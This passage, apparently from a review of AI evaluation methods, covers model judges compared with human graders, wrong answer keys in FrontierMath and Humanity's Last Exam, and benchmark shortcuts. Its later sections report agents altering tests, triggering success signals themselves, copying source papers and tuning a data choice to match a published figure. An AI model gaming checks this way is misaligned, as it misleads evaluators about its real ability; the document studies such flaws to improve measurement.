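| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.90 | 41.7% | +25 points |
| Panel of all three | 2.46 | 22.6% | +6 points |

Only 44.7% of the panel's passes were also human passes, but one annotator's passes matched the other's only 42.9% of the time, so this figure alone does not show that the panel was lenient. All three judges gave higher average scores and passed more responses than the annotators, which is better evidence of leniency. Chance could explain the panel's gap (19 passes against an average of 14 per annotator), but Gemini's gap is too large for that.

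The panel's leniency affected its scores more than its pass rate. Its average score was 0.78 points too high, or 16% of the scale, but much of the excess was at the bottom of the scale. The annotators gave 39.3% of responses a 0 and the panel gave only 11.9% a 0, partly because the panel's average is 0 only when all three judges give 0. A response that should have scored 0 but gets 2 still fails. The pass mark therefore affects both the published result and how much a lenient judge distorts it. For benchmarks that test whether a model makes a necessary check before going ahead, lowering the mark from 4 to 3 raised the average pass rate from 8.1% to 26.8%.

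A model judge gave patent drafts even more generous scores. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems turn scientific reports into complete patent applications, with legal claims defining the invention, a technical description and figures. The judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged five runs. A patent attorney then scored drafts on the same qualities, which gave 22 pairs of scores.

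| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to withstand a patent examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The judge was good at telling which drafts had better figures, but it scored the figures 2.61 points too high. Its scores for the strength of the claims were right on average but barely distinguished stronger drafts from weaker ones. The average error on claims was only 0.32 points, so the judge and the attorney must have given most drafts similar marks, leaving little difference to detect.

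The overall error was also consistently upward. It averaged 1.85 points whether or not scores above and below the attorney's were allowed to cancel out, which is possible only if the judge scored practically every draft at or above the attorney's mark. On the judge's scale, a 5 means a draft is "not comfortably filing-ready" and a 7 means it is generally solid, so an excess of nearly two points can change the advice a client would receive.

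Koike-Akino and colleagues also used the judge's reports to improve drafts. With this feedback, a fast, low-effort AI system raised its overall score from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round, while the same system revising without feedback reached 6.33. The researchers caution that a higher score from the judge does not show that a professional would see the same improvement.

In another legal test, an official committee graded the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over government contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates have two hours to analyze a case and draft a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik did reasonably well on the multiple-choice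 questions, but none passed the written part. Their judgments contained wrong citations and weak arguments.

A model judge also marked the written work by comparing it with a reference answer, and its marks often diverged from the committee's. Before the exam, the researchers had tuned their systems on five earlier exams, with fairly satisfactory results. The contrast with the real exam suggests that the earlier measurements were too optimistic, although the real exam may have been harder. The exam tested only three models, so it is better evidence that a judge and a committee can disagree than of the size of the typical error. All three models are long out of date.

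### Judges that were accurate or too strict

Two scientific benchmarks had different results. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 questions about situations in chemistry and materials laboratories. A model might see a photograph of a reaction or an instrument's output, and have to say what has gone wrong and what to do next. For every question, experts wrote four sample answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched each response to these samples, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

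Two experts then scored about a fifth of the responses from Claude Opus 4.7 without seeing the judges' marks. The published percentages imply a sample of 150 responses.

| Type of question | Responses | Judges | Experts | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 13 | 49.4% | 48.1% | +1.3 points |
| Monitoring | 6 | 63.9% | 62.5% | +1.4 points |
| Processing after the reaction | 85 | 40.3% | 40.1% | +0.2 points |
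| Characterization | 28 | 47.9% | 48.5% | −0.6 points |
| Materials science | 18 | 59.7% | 58.8% | +0.9 points |

The overall gap, weighted by the number of responses, is about +0.3 points. The judges were also accurate on individual responses. Their combined score was within half a point of the experts' average for 98% of the sample, and it typically differed from that average by half as much as the two experts differed from each other.

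However, the experts used the same scoring prompt as the judges. Its rules were to score only the first complete answer, give little credit for merely plausible advice, and cap the score when certain details were missing. The close match shows that the judges could apply these rules as the experts did. A chemist free to decide whether the advice was good enough to follow might have given different marks.

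The other benchmark, AUTOMAT, tests whether coding agents can reproduce results from published research. For *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 85 claims from ten papers. An agent receives the claim, the paper and sometimes data or code, then runs the calculations and decides whether the claim holds up. The judge is also an agent. It can open all the files from the run and compare them with an expert's step-by-step procedure, which the tested agent never sees. It scores the run from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as a success. The best of five agent setups succeeded on 53% of the claims.

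For 40 runs, a scientist who had written the original study also gave a score, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's conclusion. The scientists passed 15 runs. The judge passed 13 of those and none of the others, so there were two false fails and no false passes, a signed gap of −5 points. Because the scientists failed only 25 runs, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 11%.

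On average, the judge scored runs 0.325 points lower than the scientists did. Most of the difference came from five runs that the scientists gave a 3 and the judge gave a 1. These runs would have failed either way, so the judge's strictness, like the leniency of the panel in *TraceDance*, affected the average score more than the success rate. The judge was strictest on claims that the agent had to reproduce mainly from the text of the paper. Huang and colleagues discussed the differences with the scientists and found that the scientists often gave credit for sensible partial progress because they knew how difficult such work is. The judge marked runs down when exact outputs or method details were missing.

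One run from the full benchmark shows how hard it can be to say what counts as success. The claim was that a model predicted the phases of metal alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 within a certain temperature range. The agent did not know which column of the data held the temperature, so it chose a likely one, tried several ranges and kept the one that came closest to the published figure, at 0.8894. It had chosen the wrong column, but the run still counted as mostly reproduced, with full marks for the accuracy of the result and 2 out of 5 for scientific rigor. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent found the right number without confirming what the paper claimed.

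### Do judges favor their own developer's models?

OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models tend to prefer their own answers. If that is the reason, the grader's scores for OpenAI's models are too high, but lower agreement could also mean that they are too low. Some drop was to be expected, because experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's.

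Min and colleagues tested two judges for favoritism on 3,945 test cases. They compared how each judge scored its own responses with how it scored other models' responses, using the other judges' scores for the same responses as the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter than the other judges in general, but less so with its own responses, which gave it an advantage of 0.22 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear preference for its own responses. Each model's rank stayed the same when its own judge was removed from the panel.

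Li and colleagues' results also show little sign of judges favoring their own answers. On 100 chemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 3.5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them. Gemini scored its own answers 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 scored them, but it also gave most of the models higher scores than GPT-5.5 did. These comparisons can detect only differences between judges, so a human grader would be needed to reveal whether all of them overrate AI writing in general.

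### How strict were the experts?

METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged, so a low score for AI work does not always mean it is much worse than human work. For a similar check in LabOPBench, five PhD-level chemists and five undergraduates, all with laboratory experience, answered the 100 chemistry questions without outside help. The judges scored their answers by the same rules as the models'.

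| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| PhD-level chemists | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
| Undergraduates | 31.0% |

The score of 43.7% was only about two points below the average for the PhD group, whose members scored between 40.8% and 48.4%. Without these human results, it would look poor. The scoring rules are evidently very demanding, and even experienced chemists seldom gave answers as complete as the best sample answers. Five people are too few to establish which group is better, but their scores show that the benchmark's percentages do not measure the share of decisions a chemist would accept.

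In the patent study, a human drafter with hundreds of filed inventions also wrote some of the applications. The judge scored most of the AI systems above this person, especially for technical disclosure and figures, the two qualities on which its scores most exceeded the attorney's. The AI systems' lead is therefore reliable only if the judge overscored human and AI drafts by the same amount. It might overscore AI drafts more if, for example, it favors length or tidy diagrams.

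The estimate of the patent judge's error also depends entirely on one attorney's marks. If this attorney is unusually severe, a typical attorney would disagree with the judge by less. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same products disagreed almost 30% of the time, so a second attorney might well have given different marks. The scientists in AUTOMAT, by contrast, tended to give credit for partial work, which could make an accurate judge look strict.

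### What the lenient judges lacked

Four of the studies show how far the judge's scores were above or below people's. The studies use different scales, so the last column of the table gives the difference as a percentage of each scale's full range.

| Study | Reference answer | Other help for the judge | Human check | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koike-Akino and colleagues | None | Long checklist, general scoring scale, complete draft with figures | 22 pairs of scores, one attorney | +21% |
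| Min and colleagues | None | Rubric for each behavior, record of the agent's work | 84 responses, two annotators each | +16% |
| Li and colleagues | Four graded answers per question | Detailed scoring rules, no images | 150 responses, two experts each | +0.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Expert's procedure, with code where available | General scoring scale, all files from the run | 40 runs, one scientist each | −8% |

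Access to the files does not explain the pattern. The patent judge was the most generous of the four even though it could read the entire application and inspect every figure, while the laboratory judges were the most accurate without seeing the images that the questions were about.

A detailed rubric does not explain it either. The patent judge had a long list of legal and technical points to check, but the scale was general. A score of 8 meant a strong draft with limited room for improvement, and the judge had to decide what that looked like for a particular invention. Each rubric in *TraceDance* was specific to a behavior but had to cover many different situations. The annotators complained most often that the boundaries between neighboring scores were unclear.

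The two lenient judges both lacked an example of good work on the task. A judge without a reference must work out what a good answer would contain, and may not notice what is missing. This explanation also fits the results in mathematics, where Ma and colleagues found that judges were too generous without help and that a marking scheme removed more than half of the excess. The mathematics evidence is stronger because the same judges marked the same proofs with and without the scheme.

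For professional work, this remains an inference from four small studies that differ in many other ways, including the field, the judging model and who did the checking. The experts in LabOPBench followed the judges' own instructions, which probably brought the two sets of scores closer together. Shared instructions can't be the whole reason, though, since the annotators in TraceDance also used the judges' rubrics and still gave much lower scores. In the Polish exam, the judge had a reference answer and still often disagreed with the committee, so a reference does not guarantee accurate marking. A legal judgment can be well argued in several ways, so a single reference may be less useful for grading one than for grading a calculation with a known procedure.

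## Audits of tasks and answer keys

A reference answer can make a model judge more accurate only if the answer is right. In an audit, experts examine the questions and answer keys instead of the AI's work. They look for answer-key errors, which are wrong reference answers or questions so badly stated that the reference answer cannot be right.

### How a wrong key changes a score

If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 90%. It can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the errors in the key.

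A wrong key can also raise a score. This happens when a system gives the same wrong answer as the key, either because it saw the key in training or because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. Let *e* be the share of questions with wrong keys. Among those questions, let *c* be the share that the system answers correctly and *m* the share on which its answer matches the wrong key. Then:

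signed gap = *e* × (*m* − *c*)

The table applies this to three invented systems and a test of 100 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Shares the keys' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 sound questions | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Right answers to the 10 with wrong keys | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Benchmark score | 90% | 45% | 53% |
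| True score | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| Signed gap | −10 points | −5 points | +7 points |

A capable system answers most of the wrongly keyed questions correctly and is marked wrong, so it usually loses points, and it loses more as it improves. Wrong keys therefore shrink the differences between systems. The first two systems in the table are really 50 points apart, but their scores differ by only 45. Lenient judges of mathematical proofs, by contrast, inflated scores, and they inflated those of weak models most.

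### FrontierMath before its audit

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares the result with the key. According to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) in *FrontierMath*, a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer, because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. A model is just as unlikely to match a wrong key by luck.

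Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the original estimate of the error rate at 7% and says Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Epoch assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

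That article examined how many problems in Tiers 1 to 3 current models could solve at all. Across more than 120 runs, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. GPT-5 alone made 32 attempts at the whole set and solved 46% at least once, with fewer new solutions as the attempts went on. The researcher then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Epoch concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing for errors.

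A model may fail a problem on every attempt because the answer key is wrong and its correct answers are rejected. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three broadly similar cases that Epoch found in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, and regrading turned failures into passes for GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Another had a faulty problem statement, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch corrected the wording. The third was a public sample problem that several models had answered correctly as written, but its author had meant to ask a different question. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each is worth about 2 percentage points.

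### Version 2 of FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

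GPT-5.4 Pro has scores on both versions. The earlier scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the later ones from Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, which tracks benchmark results.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on version 1 | 50% | 38% |
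| GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 | 82.5% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's score rose by about 32 points on Tiers 1 to 3 and 20 on Tier 4. These increases don't measure the scoring error exactly, because they compare separate runs on slightly different sets of problems, but they are close to what the errors alone would produce. If the model's true success rate was 82.5% and it got no credit on the 43% of problems with errors, it should have scored about 47% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, and it scored 50%. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives 36%, compared with an actual score of 38%.

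The calculation fits GPT-5.5 less well. It predicts an old Tier 4 score of 45%, but Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, reports an old score of about 35% and a new one of 72.5%. With fewer than 50 problems, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

The correction also changes how to interpret the 2025 estimate. In Tiers 1 to 3, 172 of the 300 original problems (57%) needed no correction, and models had solved the same share at least once. These may not be exactly the same problems, but many that seemed too hard for AI probably just had faulty statements or answer keys.

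FrontierMath is also worth checking for wrong answer keys that raise scores, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. A model trained on wrong solutions would have lost points when Epoch corrected them, but GPT-5.4 Pro's score rose. In Tiers 1 to 3, it had solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held or could see and 42% of those that Epoch kept back. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

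The errors seem to have changed the ranking of models much less than their scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, describes the rankings as broadly similar before and after the corrections. The old version was therefore still roughly reliable for choosing between two models, but a score of 50% on it was a misleading estimate of the share of such problems that AI could solve.

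Since then, models have come close to the maximum on Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. On the old Tier 4, a perfect system would have scored about 62% if it had lost the point on every problem with an error. Scores near the maximum are also evidence that the new keys are sound, because a model that works out its own answers is very unlikely to match 40 wrong ones. This evidence would be weaker if the reviewers had taken any of the corrected answers from AI systems, since newer models might repeat the same mistakes, but the human review was meant to prevent that.

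### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. They kept only questions for which the answers of leading models at the time did not match the answer key. But a mismatch can occur because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and this filter could not distinguish between the two cases.

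Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can more than double the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 100 have wrong keys. If models answer 60% of the 900 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 540 of them and keeps 360. If the models' answers never match a wrong key, the filter also keeps all 100 questions with wrong keys. Their share rises from 10% to 22%.

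Human review could have removed many of the wrong chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but it was brief. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own agent on it. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse then audited all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an agent called Crow together with outside experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

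One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. Metacelsus, a commenter on Hacker News, cited it as a "gotcha" because the official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. A chemist who answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would get no credit.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam ran their own check and revised their paper. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they put the error rate at 18%, based on how often experts disagreed with the answer key on a health-focused group of questions. Under conditions closer to FutureHouse's, they found 25%, according to the same post. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much disagreement makes an answer wrong. A conflict with published research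 also doesn't prove an answer wrong, because the research may be mistaken or concern a slightly different question.

Even FutureHouse's figure has only a modest effect on the overall score. If 29% of the 321 questions have wrong answer keys, about 93 questions are affected, and the maximum score for the whole benchmark falls by 3.7 points. At 18%, it falls by 2.3 points. The maximum would be much lower if other fields had similar error rates, but the audit did not cover them.

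FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller, checked set of chemistry and biology questions. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on the full benchmark and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools. Measuring how much the wrong answer keys lowered these scores would require results for the same model on both the original questions and a corrected version, as with FrontierMath.

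### Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad problems taken from contest pages and a mathematics forum. By early 2026, leading models scored about 85% on it. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the remaining 15% was due to model errors.

A mathematician with doctoral-level training read every problem twice. The researchers edited 647 problems (14.6%), mostly to repair formatting or restore missing information, and labeled 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for a grader that compares final answers. If a model had lost the point on all 247, these problems alone would account for more than a third of its missing score. They fall into four groups, with some overlap:

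- 115 ask for a proof, although the key contains only a short statement such as "Proven".
- 61 originally came with an image, which in most cases was missing.
- 54 ask for an estimate, which the contest would have given partial credit.
- 25 are not usable questions, for example because they are empty or include their own solution.

In most of the examples, a good answer received no credit. One problem was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but there was no figure. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it, and the judge marked the reply incorrect. GPT-5 gave this kind of reply to 28 of the 61 image problems, and the judges credited only one. On an estimation problem, its answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the contest but received none on the benchmark.

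Another question was an example of the opposite error. It asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem at a particular 2023 contest. No one could work this out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 answered correctly. Ballon and colleagues see this as a sign that the model's training data may have included the contest material.

Ballon and colleagues then tested the original benchmark's judge, Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's developers trained to compare answers with the key. They had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade five models on the 4,181 remaining problems. Omni-Judge gave three of the models lower scores than GPT-5 mini did in every field of mathematics, and its scores for them were 6.7 to 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter of the problems. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two judges' overall scores were almost the same. Switching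 from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the question or its answer key was faulty. In the others, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. Since GPT-5's overall score barely changed, Omni-Judge must have passed roughly as many of its wrong answers as it failed correct ones. For the three models whose scores Omni-Judge lowered, it failed more correct answers than it passed wrong ones.

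A better judge can make the effect of a bad answer key worse. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but there are others, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 gave a more general answer, which the researchers confirmed was correct. The better judge, GPT-5 mini, followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct for the wrong reasons.

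The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers in those 100 cases, but Ballon and colleagues did not check the keys systematically. When a model is right and the key is wrong, two judges that grade against the key will usually both fail the answer, so such cases rarely appear among the disagreements. The true number of wrong keys is probably much higher than this sample suggests.

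### Faulty rubrics in a finance benchmark

Wrong answer keys are harder to define when the key is a rubric. FrontierFinance, from the company Samaya, has 220 questions of the kind investors ask and 11,543 rubric items in total. A former hedge fund analyst who writes the newsletter The Agentic Analyst found faults in 163 of the 220 rubrics (74%) and judged 75 bad enough for a correct answer to fail.

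Some of the faults are plain errors. One question asked for the brewer Molson Coors' sales volumes by brand and region, but 52 of the 53 essential data items in the rubric were about net sales in dollars. Other faults come from treating judgments as facts. For a question about Norwegian Cruise Line's debt, 191 of 199 rubric items reproduced one analyst's financial model, including its assumptions, so an equally sound model with different assumptions would lose almost every point.

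The author competes with Samaya and therefore ran a blind check on 73 rubrics that the author considered faulty and 20 that seemed sound. AI agents argued for and against each rubric without knowing which group it came from, and another agent then gave a verdict. The author ran the procedure once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Claude Opus 5. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 suspect rubrics and in 5 of the 20 others.

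The two models agreed much less about how serious the problems were. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 54 of the 73 would make a correct answer fail, while Claude Opus 5 judged that 29 would. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict on only 11 of 20 repeated cases. The check supports the claim that many of the rubrics are flawed, but it doesn't establish exactly how many points were lost.

All 11 systems on the leaderboard scored lower in categories with more faulty rubrics, as we would expect if the faults made them lose points. But the leaderboard has only six categories, and topics that are hard to write rubrics for may also be hard to answer questions about.

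### Which errors an audit finds

In most of these audits, AI systems helped to flag suspect questions and people made the final decisions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro worked in much the same way. On FrontierMath, expert review of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems, while the AI-assisted review led to corrections or removals in 42%. Solving one of these problems from scratch can take a mathematician days, so a human reviewer is likely to follow the author's solution and may miss a mistake in it. A model can attempt every problem many times, and if it repeatedly reaches an answer that differs from the key, the problem is worth rechecking.

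However, an audit that starts from such disagreements will mainly find errors that lower scores. The invented system that shares the keys' mistakes scores 53%, although its true score is 46%. If auditors check only the questions it failed, they will see just two of the ten wrong keys, because the system got credit on the other eight. Its answer to one of those two questions was right, so the correction raises its score to 54%, even further from its true score. Reviewing only the failures of web agents had the same effect.

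AI reviewers make this problem harder to notice, since they are least likely to flag an answer key with a mistake they would make themselves. To find such errors, people also have to check questions that models appear to get right. FutureHouse did this by auditing every text-only question in its two subjects, regardless of how the models had answered.

How much an audit misses depends on the type of question. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that picks a wrong answer at random will match a wrong key a third of the time. Such matches should be rarer on Humanity's Last Exam, at least for the models used to select the questions, because the filter removed any question on which their answers agreed with the key. They should be rarest on FrontierMath, where the answers are almost impossible to guess. Wrong keys could cancel out GPT-5.4 Pro's 32-point rise on Tiers 1 to 3 only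 if the model matched them and the reviewers missed them on about a third of the problems, which is hardly plausible.

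## Controlled experiments: shortcuts, leaked answers and tuning to the grader

Controlled experiments can expose a misleading score even when the tasks and answer keys look sound. Researchers change one thing, such as the agent, its access to the answers or the wording of the questions, and compare the scores. If the score rises but ability hasn't changed, something else caused the rise.

### An agent that does nothing

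The simplest experiment of this kind uses an agent with no ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on τ-bench, the customer-service predecessor to τ²-Bench.

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The scripted grader checks for an unchanged database, so an agent that sends only empty replies also passes every one of these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline section, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. Another 2% of the airline tasks accept a reply that lists every possible answer, so an agent could reach 40% without solving anything.

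A score of 38% on this section is therefore no evidence of ability, much as 25% is no evidence on a multiple-choice test with four options. But the experiment does not show how much the benchmark overstated GPT-4o's ability, because GPT-4o could fail an impossible task by granting the request, and some of its passes probably came from applying the rules correctly. Counting those passes would require examining its trajectories.

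Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a sound benchmark must meet:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task targets.
- Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate task validity, while incomplete unit tests and overly strict text matching violate outcome validity. The researchers combined both conditions with rules for reporting results in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table shows the new flaws whose effects the researchers measured.

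| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders ignore irrelevant extra text and accept some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can alter the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary their inputs too little | About 31 points too high |
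| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites changed and broke the checks | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show how much an agent could gain from the flaw, not how much any leading model actually gained. The KernelBench figure is closer to a signed gap, because the researchers re-examined code that an AI system had already produced and the benchmark had accepted.

The OSWorld figure needs the most care. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%). UI-TARS, the agent tested, could have lost the full 28 points on the Chrome tasks only if it would otherwise have completed all 13. Across the whole benchmark of about 360 tasks, 13 broken ones can lower a score by at most 3.6 points.

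Most of the flaws in the table raise scores, partly because an agent that does nothing or cheats can reveal only false passes. To find false failures, evaluators can submit a solution known to be correct and see whether the grader accepts it, which the checklist also recommends. This test can detect flaws like the one Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger found in mathematics benchmarks. According to Zhu and colleagues, unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores there by 5.3%.

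### What developers have repaired

Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of repairs on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. One check searched a log for signs that the agent had attempted a certain attack, but didn't confirm that the attack had worked. This made scores 32.5 points too high. Agents also passed one type of attack suspiciously often, which led to the discovery that they could trigger the sign of success themselves, without going through the application. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by 10 points.

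Other repairs are less complete. Cui and colleagues found that the repaired version of OSWorld still rejected good work. Vaghasiya and colleagues found false passes in τ²-Bench, one of which came from the old τ-bench flaw.

That audit of τ²-Bench nevertheless found more false fails than false passes. Similarly, the checklist identified ways to score too high on WebArena, but Lù and colleagues found that WebArena's scripts scored real agents too low. A flaw that lets an idle agent do well may have little effect on an agent that tries to do the work.

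### Scores with and without the shortcut

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for shortcuts that had changed a score. They wanted evidence that the benchmark had made the shortcut available, that the agent had used it, and that the grader had credited the result. An agent that opens a file containing the answer but never uses the answer has not inflated its score.

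Where they also had a score for the same task without the shortcut, they subtracted it from the score with the shortcut to calculate the inflation. This is not a signed gap, because it does not involve expert grades. They report the inflation for five such cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | What raised the score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
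| EdgeBench, scoring | The scoring procedure had a loophole | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback during the run revealed too much | 0.835 |
| Test of causal reasoning | The order of the data gave away part of the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents found the paper that contained the solution | 0.447 |

In the causal test, a program must work out from data which variables influence which others. The data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 for the same task without it. The submitted code looked normal, and only someone who knew how the benchmark generated its data could see the shortcut.

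The Frontier Science comparison is less convincing. Shao and colleagues say it compares runs on the same tasks, but the figure equals the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average of the remaining runs (0.403). If the agents' own searching determined which runs found the paper, the more persistent runs might have scored higher even without it.

All five scores were inflated, but they can't be used to estimate the average inflation across benchmarks, because the researchers could calculate it only where they already knew of a flaw. Researchers built the causal test's shortcut themselves as a probe. EdgeBench's developers found its two flaws while building the benchmark, so those flaws may never have affected a published result.

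A benchmark's average score rises by the share of affected runs multiplied by the average inflation in those runs. If 5% of runs gain 0.8 each, the average rises by 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 examine 2,385 trajectories, mostly produced by other models, from 15 benchmarks to see how common such runs are. It flagged 431 (18%) as having misleading scores because of a shortcut or grading flaw. Of these, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems from OpenAI, where it flagged 67% of the passing runs. In most of the flagged Frontier Science runs, the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution.

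The rate was much lower elsewhere. GPT-5.5 flagged 100 of the other 1,891 trajectories, or 5.3%. Some of the flagged trajectories came from batches the researchers had chosen because they looked suspicious. Without these batches, the figure is 45 out of 1,413, or 3.2%. More than half of those 45 came from one benchmark, AutoLab. Five batches had no flagged trajectories.

These counts depend on a model judge, which the researchers compared with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. The judge correctly flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied the source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which it had worked out the answer. The true number of copied solutions may therefore be somewhat higher than the judge's count.

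Whether copying from a paper is a fault depends on what a reader wants to know. A working scientist would be wise to look for a published solution. A Frontier Science score that includes copied solutions may be a fair guide to how often an agent can supply an answer, but it overstates how often the agent could derive an unpublished one. The same applies to the WebVoyager tasks that a simple search agent could solve.

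### New and reworded questions

A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. But difficulty is hard to match, so a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. It helps to test several models on both sets and compare how much each model's score drops.

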